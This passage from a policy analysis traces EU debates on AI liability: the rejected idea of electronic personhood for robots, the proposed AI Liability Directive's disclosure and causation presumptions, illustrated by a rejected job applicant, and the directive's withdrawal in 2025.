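As with the data producer's right, the industry that seemed likely to benefit from the 2016 proposals did not want them. The VDMA, a German engineering association whose members include Siemens and the robot manufacturer Kuka, called them too complicated and too early, according to Lincoln Daily News. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran its robotics department, thought a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. The draft would have brought the association's members strict liability, registration and compulsory insurance in exchange for a cap on property claims.

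In April 2018, 162 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood for robots. They said the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They argued that its supporters wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots. In their view, this assumption overrated even the most advanced machines and drew too much on science fiction and sensational press announcements.

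The signatories then considered three legal models for a robot's status and rejected all of them:

- **A human being.** The robot would then hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans.
- **A company.** Companies have people behind them who represent and direct them, and a robot does not.
- **A trust**, in which one person manages property for another's benefit. This is complicated, and a human trustee would still be responsible in the end.

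The objection to the human model is convincing, but Parliament had not proposed that model, although Delvaux's phrase about "specific rights" made it easy to think so. The company argument is weaker, because makers and owners would have backed each robot's fund and the register would have named them. The claim that robots' abilities were exaggerated applied to the robots of 2018 and would lose force as machines improved. The signatories gave less attention to the problem of money, which does not depend on how capable the robot is.

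Delvaux replied on 13 April that Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status for robots, and that the experts had read only part of her report (Hansens, *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). She preferred a risk-based approach, under which the person best placed to prevent a risk is responsible for it.

She was right about what Parliament had adopted. Her account of her own preference fits the 2016 draft less well, because there she had wanted strict liability "as a rule". The letter also surprised her because some of the signatories had contributed to the report. One was Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer who helped organise the letter. In a 2016 study of the draft for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Nevejans had advised the committee to disregard legal personality for robots, so it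 had heard much the same objection before it voted.

### The Commission's answer

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had indicated the Commission's position in the February 2017 debate. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery and product safety, and said the Commission was reviewing the Product Liability Directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. That consultation was part of the same January 2017 package as the data producer's right.

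The formal reply came on 16 May 2017, three months after the resolution. The work it announced, as listed by National Law Review, covered product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, but not a new status for robots.

In its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018, the Commission promised more investment, ethics guidelines, and guidance on how the Product Liability Directive applied to new technology, but did not take up electronic personhood. The strategy appeared less than two weeks after the open letter became public, but the letter probably did not decide the matter, since Moedas had favoured adapting existing law more than a year earlier.

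In June 2019 an expert group that the Commission had appointed to advise on AI policy recommended that lawmakers not give AI systems or robots legal personality. The group saw a serious moral hazard, because people who could pass the cost of accidents on to a machine would take less care to avoid them.

### The Expert Group on liability

The Commission had also appointed an Expert Group on liability and new technologies, which published the fullest official argument against personhood in November 2019. The group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because the harm caused by even fully autonomous technology generally results from risks that a human or an existing company has created or controls. Where it does not, the group thought new duties on people would work better than giving the technology legal personality.

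The experts then considered compensation, using a self-driving car as their example. If the car is liable, the victim recovers money only if someone has insured it or given it assets. If its assets are too small, she will pursue the people who profit from the car, and courts will have to decide when to pierce an "electronic veil" and hold those people liable. If its assets are large enough, she receives what she would have received under ordinary liability and insurance. The experts also pointed out that a car's liability would mean little unless the car could acquire property, so legislators would have to settle how a machine owns things and makes contracts.

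In its 2019 report, the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies favoured strict liability for the operators of risky technology and easier rules of proof for victims. It did not address legal personality in company law, including whether an AI system might one day sit on a board of directors.

Some legal scholars thought the Expert Group had dismissed electronic personhood too quickly. They agreed that robots are objects and that most need no legal status. But they argued that the law gives companies personality because it is useful, and that it could be useful for some kinds of technology too. When an autonomous vehicle crashes, the victim may have to choose between suing the maker, the owner, the driver and the software supplier. If the vehicle were a registered entity with minimum capital and insurance, the victim would have one defendant. The people who built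 and ran the vehicle could hold shares in it and divide its income and losses in proportion to their holdings.

This resolves part of the dilemma, because the entity would have investors and income of its own. But lawmakers could also give the victim a single defendant by making one existing party, such as the manufacturer, pay first. The same scholars generally preferred clear strict liability of that kind. They objected mainly to ruling out personhood for all technologies at once, and did not show that any robot needed it in 2019.

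### Parliament reverses itself

After a new Parliament took office in July 2019, the Legal Affairs Committee returned to liability with a different rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted his resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and stated that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

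The Expert Group had reasoned similarly eleven months earlier. A draft law annexed to the resolution stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In a separate resolution on intellectual property the same day, Parliament opposed legal personality for AI because it might discourage human creators.

The doctrinal explanation fits this case better than industry lobbying or political deadlock. Lobbying also helps explain the outcome, but less well, because the VDMA objected to most of the package, yet insurance and registration stayed in Parliament's requests longer than personhood did. There was no political deadlock, because the Commission never put a proposal to the Council. Personhood lost support first among lawyers and experts, and then in Parliament, which had raised the idea. Its association with robot rights made it easier to drop, but the main problem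 was that it was still unclear who would supply the money to compensate victims.

### Since 2020

The EU has not returned to the idea of electronic personhood for robots. The AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people, companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI systems.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. In 2022 Idaho's legislature denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons. Legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of campaigns to give rights to rivers, lakes and animals, and to have added AI to the list. The laws are therefore little evidence of whether anyone had examined electronic personhood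 as a way to compensate victims. They also cost companies nothing, which may be why they passed easily.

Some researchers still defend a limited form of the idea. In October 2025 a group at Google DeepMind argued that personhood is a bundle of separable rights and duties. On this view, a society could give an AI system only the ones that solve a practical problem, such as whom to hold accountable when no human owner can be found, without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

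In 2025, by contrast, members of the Missouri and Ohio legislatures introduced bills aimed specifically at AI. Ohio's HB 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying. It would also make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm it causes and leave developers liable for defects, issues that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah left open.

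## What the AI Liability Directive would have changed, 2018–2022

The European Parliament and the Commission's advisers rejected making AI systems themselves liable, and victims still had to prove which person or company was to blame. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 and later withdrew, would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had influenced what its system did. The directive would not have created new duties of care.

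### What a victim has to prove

Fault liability requires a causal link between a breach of duty and the damage. When an AI system comes between them, the breach must have influenced the system's output, and the output must have caused the damage. The European Commission thought the first part of this link was especially hard to prove, because outsiders can rarely show why an opaque system produced a particular result.

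*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report to the Commission by its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the example of a smoke detector that fails to go off. Flawed wiring is easy to see, but finding a software error takes careful analysis of the code. If the software has changed by learning from new data, even experts may struggle to explain what it did. The victim may have to pay for that analysis before knowing whether she has a case.

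A victim's chances of winning compensation also depend on where she lives, since the EU has harmonised only a few parts of tort law. Most continental courts traditionally want near certainty, or at least a high probability, before they accept a fact as proved, whereas courts in common-law countries such as Ireland require only a probability above 50%. In most countries the victim has to prove fault, but Bulgarian, Estonian, Hungarian and Slovak law presumes it. Some countries do not compensate purely financial loss unless the defendant had a contract with the victim or broke a specific rule.

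The Expert Group concluded that national laws gave victims of new technology at least basic protection, and it recommended adjusting those laws rather than replacing them.

### The Expert Group and Parliament

The Expert Group wanted strict liability for the operators of risky technology. It also wanted producers to build in logging where the records would typically be essential to establish what had gone wrong, provided the cost and the effect on other people's rights were proportionate. Self-driving cars would need logs, but a talking doll would not, because its log would contain children's conversations.

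If a log was missing, or the company withheld it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove. The experts gave the example of two self-driving cars that collide after exchanging signals about which should go first. If one owner refuses to disclose her car's log, the court presumes that her car signaled the other to go first and then went ahead anyway.

The group also wanted to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who broke a safety rule, if the damage was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. In other cases, victims would normally still have to prove causation, but courts could relax that requirement after weighing factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed to the damage and who could read its data. If proving fault was disproportionately difficult or expensive, the defendant would have to prove it was not at fault.

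The European Parliament went further on strict liability in its October 2020 resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. The resolution's annex was a complete draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. An operator was anyone who had some control over the system's risks and either benefited from its use or continuously supplied its data and technical support. Operators could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Their only general defence was force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control, although a victim's own contribution to the accident would reduce or end their liability.

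In return, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that led to financial loss. These caps applied to each operation of a system, so several people hurt in one accident would have shared the €2 million. Operators also had to carry insurance. For all other AI systems, the draft kept fault liability but presumed the operator was at fault unless it could show, for instance, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates.

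In Parliament's draft, members left the annex listing high-risk systems blank for the Commission to fill in and review at least every six months.

### The Commission's lighter version

The Commission considered strict liability with compulsory insurance and put it off. Its consultation in 2021 and early 2022 drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer groups and academics strongly supported strict liability, but most businesses thought it disproportionate. Businesses, especially smaller ones, were more supportive of easier rules of proof, as long as the burden did not shift completely to the defendant.

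The Commission proposed only rules on evidence. It put off a decision on strict liability because, it reasoned, national traditions differed and the products most likely to justify it were not yet widely available. Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the Commission would have reviewed the case for strict liability five years after that. Even if Parliament and the Council had adopted the proposal in 2024, the review would not have been due until about 2031.

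The European Commission rejected the Expert Group's idea of reversing the burden of proof because it feared this would hamper innovation. It instead chose rebuttable presumptions, which a defendant can defeat with evidence, as the least interventionist tool.

### Article 3: disclosure of evidence

The AI Act, still a draft in 2022, required companies to document and log high-risk systems but gave victims no right to see the records. Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let a court order their disclosure. The order could have applied to the provider, which puts the system on the market, or to the user, meaning the business or other body that uses it.

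The victim could ask a court to order disclosure of evidence before suing anyone. She first had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, and then present facts that made her claim plausible. If she had already sued, she could obtain evidence from another company only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, taking trade secrets into account. EU Law Analysis (2023), a blog on EU law, noted that the right to disclosure was therefore not absolute.

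If a defendant disobeyed a court order for evidence, the court would have had to presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. Refusing to provide evidence before the case reached court would not have triggered it.

### Article 4: the presumption of causation

Under Article 4, the court would have presumed the first part of the causal link, from the defendant's fault to the system's output, if three conditions held:

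1. The defendant had breached a duty of care that was directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The victim had to prove this, unless the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
3. The victim had proved the second part of the link, that the output caused her damage.

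If a company flew a drone outside its permitted area and it hit someone there, the court would presume that the breach influenced the drone's behaviour, because it probably did. The court would not presume this if the company had only failed to register the drone, because registration does not affect how a drone flies.

For high-risk systems, the proposal narrowed the first condition. A provider was at fault only if it had broken an AI Act duty on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of problems. Users were at fault if they ignored the instructions for use or gave the system data under their control that was irrelevant to its purpose, and a victim could also rely on other duties of care.

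The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For other AI systems, it applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for her to prove the link. Private individuals were exempt unless they had interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they should have.

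Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it. Recital 15 further limited the directive by excluding damage that followed from a human decision when the AI system had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a victim could trace such harm to a person's act as easily as if no AI had been involved. This reasoning holds for a doctor who considers an AI system's suggestion before deciding, but much less well for a clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day.

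### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, unlike its companion proposal, became law. The revised law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), covers software, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Developers are strictly liable even for defects that arise after sale through updates or machine learning under their control. National law may not cap the compensation.

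The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets much the same help with evidence as the AI Liability Directive would have given her. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence once her claim is plausible, and presume a defect if it does not comply. They can also presume a defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her allegation is likely to be true.

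According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones.

The revised Product Liability Directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. The directive also does not cover harm caused by a business's careless use of a product that is not defective. The AI Liability Directive would therefore have mattered most in those cases.

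### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a planning job at a logistics company. The company uses screening software that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects anyone below 60. The vendor trained the software on the CVs of people its customers had hired, who were mostly men, and it marks down long career breaks, which women take more often. Her CV includes a long career break and scores 52, and she receives a rejection four minutes after applying. A male friend with a nearly identical CV but no career break gets an interview. She loses €30,000 in pay before she finds other work.

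#### Under existing law

Her best claim today is against the employer, under EU sex discrimination rules that every member state must put into national law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. She does not have to show that the employer was at fault, because the Court of Justice rejected that requirement in *Dekker* (1990). But she may struggle to find the facts. In *Meister* (2012) the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything may count against it.

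She generally has to sue the vendor under ordinary fault liability. Without access to the training data, she has to prove that the vendor was careless about it, that this lowered her score and that she lost the job because of the score. In countries that restrict claims for financial loss, she may fail even if she proves all of this.

#### Under the revised Product Liability Directive

She has no claim, because she has lost income without suffering an injury or losing property or data. If the rejection had led to diagnosed depression, she could argue that this counted as personal injury. She would still have to show that the software was defective, which the directive defines as failing to provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

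#### Under the proposal

In one of its examples, the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) stated that victims could ask a court for evidence when a provider of AI recruitment services had not followed the requirements. The draft AI Act listed software that filters job applications as high-risk, so Article 3 of the directive would have applied.

She would have begun by asking the vendor for its records on the training data. If the vendor refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, and the quick rejection and her friend's interview might have made her claim plausible. The records might have shown that the vendor never did the bias check that the draft AI Act required. If the vendor had disobeyed the order after she sued, the court would have presumed the breach.

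She would then have had to show that the biased data was reasonably likely to have affected her score. If she did, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the vendor proved otherwise, perhaps by showing that she scored below 60 because she lacked a required qualification. The vendor could also have avoided the presumption by showing that its records were complete enough for an expert to trace the effect.

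She would still have had to prove that the score cost her €30,000. With 300 applicants for one job, she could hardly show that she would otherwise have been hired. Some national laws compensate people for a lost chance, and the proposal left that question to national law.

The proposal would have helped her less against the employer, because it covered only fault-based claims and her discrimination claim does not depend on fault. She would have needed a separate fault-based claim, for example that the employer had ignored the vendor's instructions to monitor the results.

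| Claim against the vendor | Does the law cover her loss? | Can she see the records? | Breach lowered her score | Score cost her the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National fault law | In some countries | Depends on national procedure | She usually has to prove it | She has to prove it |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No, unless she became ill | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| AI Liability Directive | In the same countries as before | Yes, by court order | Presumed if reasonably likely | She has to prove it |

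If the software only recommended rejection and a recruiter confirmed it with a click, Recital 15 could have excluded the applicant's claim, because a person made the decision on the system's advice. The Commission did not specify how much thought the recruiter had to give the recommendation, so an employer could have taken its hiring decisions outside the directive by adding a person to the process. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company that followed it would often have had someone in that position already.

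Parliament's 2020 draft might have helped her more. If it had covered her loss, it would have presumed the employer, as an operator, to be at fault even if hiring software was not on the high-risk list. But the draft covered non-physical harm only if it was significant and led to a verifiable financial loss above a threshold that members had not set.

### Criticisms of the design

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reported that academics and stakeholders doubted whether the proposed rules would be effective and whether they fitted the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. They also questioned how the rules would affect innovation and how EU and national law would interact.

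Much depended on terms the Commission had not defined. For the job applicant to use Articles 3 and 4, a judge would have had to decide whether her claim was plausible, what disclosure was proportionate, whether the vendor's breach was reasonably likely to have affected her score, and whether she could reasonably have obtained the evidence and expertise herself. Judges in 27 countries could have answered differently, and neither she nor the vendor could have predicted the result until the Court of Justice had ruled. But national judges routinely apply similar standards, and lawmakers passed the revised Product Liability Directive even though it also relies on a vague term, "excessive difficulties".

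The lack of a common concept of fault was a bigger problem. The Commission wanted to spare companies 27 different liability regimes, but it left the definitions of fault and damage, the standard of proof and time limits to national law. It also let countries keep rules more favourable to victims. If the applicant's expert thought it 60% likely that the score had cost her the job, an Irish court could have accepted this as proof, while most continental courts would traditionally have wanted more. The Expert Group had warned in 2019 that harmonising only parts of product liability had not always produced uniform results. The Commission argued that fault and damage mean different things in different countries, so rules that left those concepts alone would fit easily into each legal system. A fuller directive would have done more for legal certainty, but governments would probably have found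 it harder to accept.

The evidence that the directive was needed was also thin. The Commission cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as the most relevant external obstacle. The survey did not measure victims' losses. The Commission projected that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. To show that national laws were about to diverge, it pointed to AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned initiatives on liability. Its explanatory memorandum cited no lawsuit that a victim had lost because an AI system was opaque.

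The Commission argued that the cost and difficulty of proof might deter victims from claiming, which would explain the lack of cases. But there would also be few cases if AI systems had not yet done much harm of this kind, and the Commission could not use its surveys to distinguish between the two explanations. Parliament had acknowledged in 2020 that the high-risk systems it wanted to regulate were still very rare and that the debate was mostly about the future.

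## How the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, 2022–2025

After the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, lawmakers set it aside for almost two years while they negotiated the AI Act. When they came back to it in 2024, many national governments doubted it was needed, and the European Parliament was split. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. On the same day, the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation in a speech in Paris. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July.

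### Waiting for the AI Act

The proposal took its main categories from the AI Act, so courts could not have ordered disclosure about a "high-risk" system, for example, until legislators had settled which systems counted as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's history of the file, lawmakers suspended their discussions until they had adopted the Act. In the meantime, only two advisory bodies gave opinions, the European Economic and Social Committee in January 2023 and the EU's data protection supervisor in October 2023.

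The revised Product Liability Directive relied less on the AI Act than the AI Liability Directive did, so Parliament and the Council could finish it first. They adopted it in October 2024, while governments were deciding whether to support the AI Liability Directive. The delay hurt the proposal because its supporters now had to show that victims of AI needed more help than the AI Act and the revised directive already gave them, whereas in 2022 they had only to show that victims needed help.

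The French government later wrote that most member states, including France, had expressed serious reservations about continuing with the proposal when officials met on 17 May 2024. France had an interest in saying so, but Sweden also recalled that it and several other countries had objected to parts of the proposal and questioned the need for it.

The European Commission sent the Council an updated text of the directive on 24 July 2024. Most of the changes aligned its wording with the final AI Act. In a companion note, Commission staff listed duties that lawmakers had added to the Act since 2022 and asked, without taking a position, whether breaching those duties should help a victim claim the presumption of causation.

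The most important of these questions concerned general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months after the Commission made its proposal. The AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks. But the presumption would have applied only if the defendant had broken a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, and Commission staff thought these new duties protected society rather than individuals. On that reading, a victim could not have relied on the presumption when a developer broke them. France asked why the proposal left these developers out.

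### Philipp Hacker's study

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which led work on the proposal, had asked for its own impact study. Its author, Philipp Hacker, was a German law professor who had already called the Commission's approach to AI liability "half-hearted" in an article. Parliament published the study on 19 September 2024.

Hacker (2024) criticised the Commission for exploring too few options and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. He wanted the directive to cover general-purpose models, other "high-impact" AI systems and ordinary software, and he discussed combining fault liability with strict liability. He also recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, to avoid 27 national versions of the rules.

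His proposals addressed many of the academic criticisms, but they went much further than the text that reluctant governments already disliked. Denmark cited the idea of a software liability law as a reason not to go beyond the existing presumption. Latvia cited the study in support of considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.

### What the governments wanted

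Hungary, which chaired the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2024, asked the other governments for written comments. Fourteen replied, and the Council's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects their answers.

Some member states thought the directive was unnecessary. France wrote that its judges could already order a party to produce evidence and presume a causal link, and asked the Council not to resume negotiations. Sweden considered its own disclosure rules adequate. Finland strongly opposed letting anyone demand evidence before suing, and found the article on causation "very difficult to understand". Czechia pointed out that nobody had experience of such cases yet. It also feared that new rules on fault would draw attention away from its strict liability rules, which already treated victims better.

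Others thought the directive would not help victims enough. Belgium objected that a company could escape it by having a person approve the AI system's recommendation, a loophole that Hacker had also criticised. The Dutch government supported the directive's goals but concluded that its conditions would make claims harder to prove in the Netherlands than they already were. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the steering failed. The owner would have to prove that the software was the cause before she could use the presumption, and she would have no easy way to tell. The Dutch proposed workshops on concrete cases to establish what problem the directive should solve.

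A few governments were more favourable to the presumption. Croatia accepted it because its own law on dangerous objects and activities contained a similar one. Lithuania would have kept it with fewer conditions, and Italy would have kept it as long as it did not become strict liability in practice.

The Hungarian presidency tried to save the text by shortening it. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024), dated 25 October, removed the distinction between high-risk and other AI systems and several conditions for the presumption of a causal link. For example, a software vendor could no longer have avoided the presumption by showing that a rejected job applicant had enough evidence to prove the link herself.

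This gave the Belgian and Dutch governments part of what they wanted. But Denmark had asked the Council to confine the directive to high-risk systems, whereas the new draft made the presumption easier to use for all other systems. The draft also would not have satisfied a government that wanted no directive.

Officials discussed the new draft on 11 November. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that a large share of countries saw no added value in the proposal, and that France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to stop it. Some countries wanted to see how the overlapping laws worked first.

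To block a law in the Council, opponents need at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Italy, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Czechia together have almost 36%. These governments had commented on the proposal but not voted on it, and some might have accepted a simpler text, but the Commission had good reason to doubt that it could get a majority.

### Divisions in Parliament

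Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who had written Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability, was the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur on the AI Liability Directive. In July 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, he was worried that it overlapped with the Product Liability Directive but thought the latter left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing work on the AI directive.

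The internal market committee, which advised on the file, was more hostile. Its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, recommended rejecting the text because he wanted to see the full effect of the Product Liability Directive first. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported similar criticism from Jorge Martín Frías, a Spanish member of the far-right Patriots for Europe group, and from the German liberal Svenja Hahn, who called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". All three took these positions before the Commission announced the withdrawal.

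Lobbyists were also divided. Technology companies argued that the Product Liability Directive already dealt with the problem, while consumer groups wanted the new law. *Updated key messages on AILD*, from the insurers' federation Insurance Europe, called for withdrawal if the directive added nothing to the two laws already passed. It argued there was no proof that losses outside the Product Liability Directive, such as those from discrimination, would be central to future AI claims. This was hard to refute because the Commission's own evidence on the point was weak.

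### The announcement and the attempts to save the proposal

The European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) on 11 February 2025, listing 37 pending proposals for withdrawal, including the AI Liability Directive. In the entry on the directive, which IAPP quoted, the Commission gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to propose another law or choose a different approach.

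The Commission had announced its intent to withdraw the directive, and the other institutions had about six months to object. It indicated that the proposal could stay open if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the following year. Poland, which had taken over the Council presidency in January, had expressed interest in continuing. Civil society groups sent the Commission an open letter calling for a strong liability framework.

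Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake" and told IAPP that the Commission had given in to technology companies that feared being held accountable for harm. But Kroet (2025), in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, reported that Andreas Schwab, a fellow German Christian Democrat, wanted to focus on the AI Act and revisit liability in two years. Voss's support came mostly from the left. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei argued that common rules would have been fairer and clearer for consumers. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak objected that the proposal had been meant to protect people and small companies, not to bully businesses.

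On 18 February the party groups' representatives on the internal market committee voted to keep working on the directive. But on 20 May the committee adopted Złotowski's opinion, which called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection. The vote was 32 to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

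Voss had planned to publish a draft report on 4 June 2025 and to have the whole Parliament vote in February 2026. But the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October.

Kroet, in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, reported that some member states and MEPs had resisted the withdrawal without success. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave as a further reason that the directive would have led countries to "apply the rules in different ways". Any directive leaves countries some freedom to do this, and Hacker had proposed a regulation as a remedy. Virkkunen's argument therefore supports a stronger law at least as well as it supports having none.

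### Did American pressure kill it?

The timing of the withdrawal made people suspicious. At an international AI summit in Paris, Vance complained of "excessive regulation" and asked for rules that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it" (eWeek, 2025). He also met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, there, and the Commission announced the withdrawal that evening. A week later, Benifei said that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as industry.

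The German Socialist Tiemo Wölken asked the Commission for its documents on the decision. When it delayed, he sued it in the EU's General Court in July 2025. He said the Commission could have used his requests to dispel the rumours about Vance. The documents might show whether officials discussed American objections, but the delay is weak evidence that they did.

The speech itself cannot have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission could hardly have drawn up a list of 37 withdrawals, with reasons, in one afternoon. It also did not need a speech to know what the new American administration thought of European technology law. The decision on AI liability could still have been made at the last minute. Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* described an earlier draft with 28 withdrawals, so the list grew at a late stage, but the totals do not show which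 files the Commission added.

American pressure explains even less of what happened before and after the announcement. Most governments had reservations in May 2024, six months before Donald Trump won the presidential election, and France, Italy and Denmark were trying to stop the proposal within days of his victory. Their written objections concerned national court procedure, overlap with the Product Liability Directive and the complexity of the text. In the months after February 2025, neither the Council nor Parliament used the chance to save the proposal. At most, American pressure may have affected when the Commission gave up and how hard it tried to persuade the governments. Cristina Frattone wrote in Verfassungsblog that US opposition might have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

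The Commission's own competitiveness agenda better explains the timing. Von der Leyen's second Commission had made simpler rules for business a priority, and more than half of the main legislative plans in its 2025 programme aimed at simplification. In Paris she defended the AI Act as one set of rules in place of 27, but promised to cut red tape. The directive was easy to drop because companies disliked it and few governments wanted it.

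The agenda also explains why the Commission gave up so soon. The Council had negotiated seriously for only about seven months, because lawmakers had spent most of the proposal's life waiting for the AI Act. The Commission left 123 other proposals pending when it gave up on this one. Its forecast of "no foreseeable agreement" was reasonable, but it could have given the Polish presidency its six months first if it had cared more about the directive.

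### The ePrivacy and patent proposals

The Commission dropped two other digital proposals at the same time. The ePrivacy Regulation would have updated the rules on online tracking. The other regulation would have made licensing more transparent for standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet a standard such as 5G or Wi-Fi.

| | AI Liability Directive | ePrivacy Regulation | Patent regulation |
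|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | September 2022 | 2017 | April 2023 |
| Progress | Parliament and Council had no position | Eight years of failed talks | Parliament had a position, Council did not |
| Commission's reason | No foreseeable agreement | No foreseeable agreement; text outdated | No foreseeable agreement |
| Parliament's response to withdrawal | Committee voted against suing | No lawsuit | Lawsuit |

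The reason was most convincing for the ePrivacy Regulation. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* noted that the Commission could also point to changes in technology and law since it had written the text. The case was less clear for the patent proposal. Parliament had adopted its position by a large majority in February 2024, and Stéphane Séjourné, the industry commissioner who defended the withdrawal, had backed the proposal as an MEP, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commission later claimed that neither Parliament nor the Council had clearly signalled support, which was hard to reconcile with Parliament's vote.

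The three proposals also had different opponents. Patent owners, including the American company Qualcomm and Finland's Nokia, stood to lose from the patent regulation, while carmakers and phone makers stood to gain. A desire within the Commission to have fewer rules and clear out stalled proposals would explain all three withdrawals better than American pressure alone.

### Parliament's lawsuit over the patent file

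Parliament took the Commission to court over patents, but not over the AI Liability Directive. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, filed the case on 14 November 2025 to meet the deadline. On 25 November, members voted 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to continue it. Euronews (2025) reported that most of the support came from left-wing groups.

*Action brought on 14 November 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) summarises Parliament's two arguments in Case C-727/25. The first is that the Commission ended the legislative process too early and without the "cogent evidence or arguments" that the Court of Justice had required in 2015. The second is that the Commission broke its duty to cooperate sincerely, because it disregarded Parliament's concerns and did not clarify its reasons.

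Preiss (2025), in *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission's right to withdraw bills*, thought Parliament faced a high bar, since in 2015 the Court had let the Commission withdraw a text even after ministers had settled their position, which they had not done on the SEP Regulation. But the 2015 case was decided on amendments, and the judges may now have to decide whether a forecast of deadlock is enough to justify a withdrawal. Preiss expected the dispute to last a few years.

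The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) record that on 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee recommended against bringing a similar case over AI liability, by 20 votes to 2 with 1 abstention. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* attributed the result to solid opposition from the centre-right. The case would also have been weaker than the patent case, because Parliament had never voted on the directive and one of its committees had asked for its rejection. Parliament's lawsuit asks the Court to annul only the patent withdrawal, so the AI Liability Directive will remain withdrawn even if Parliament wins.

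### What has taken its place

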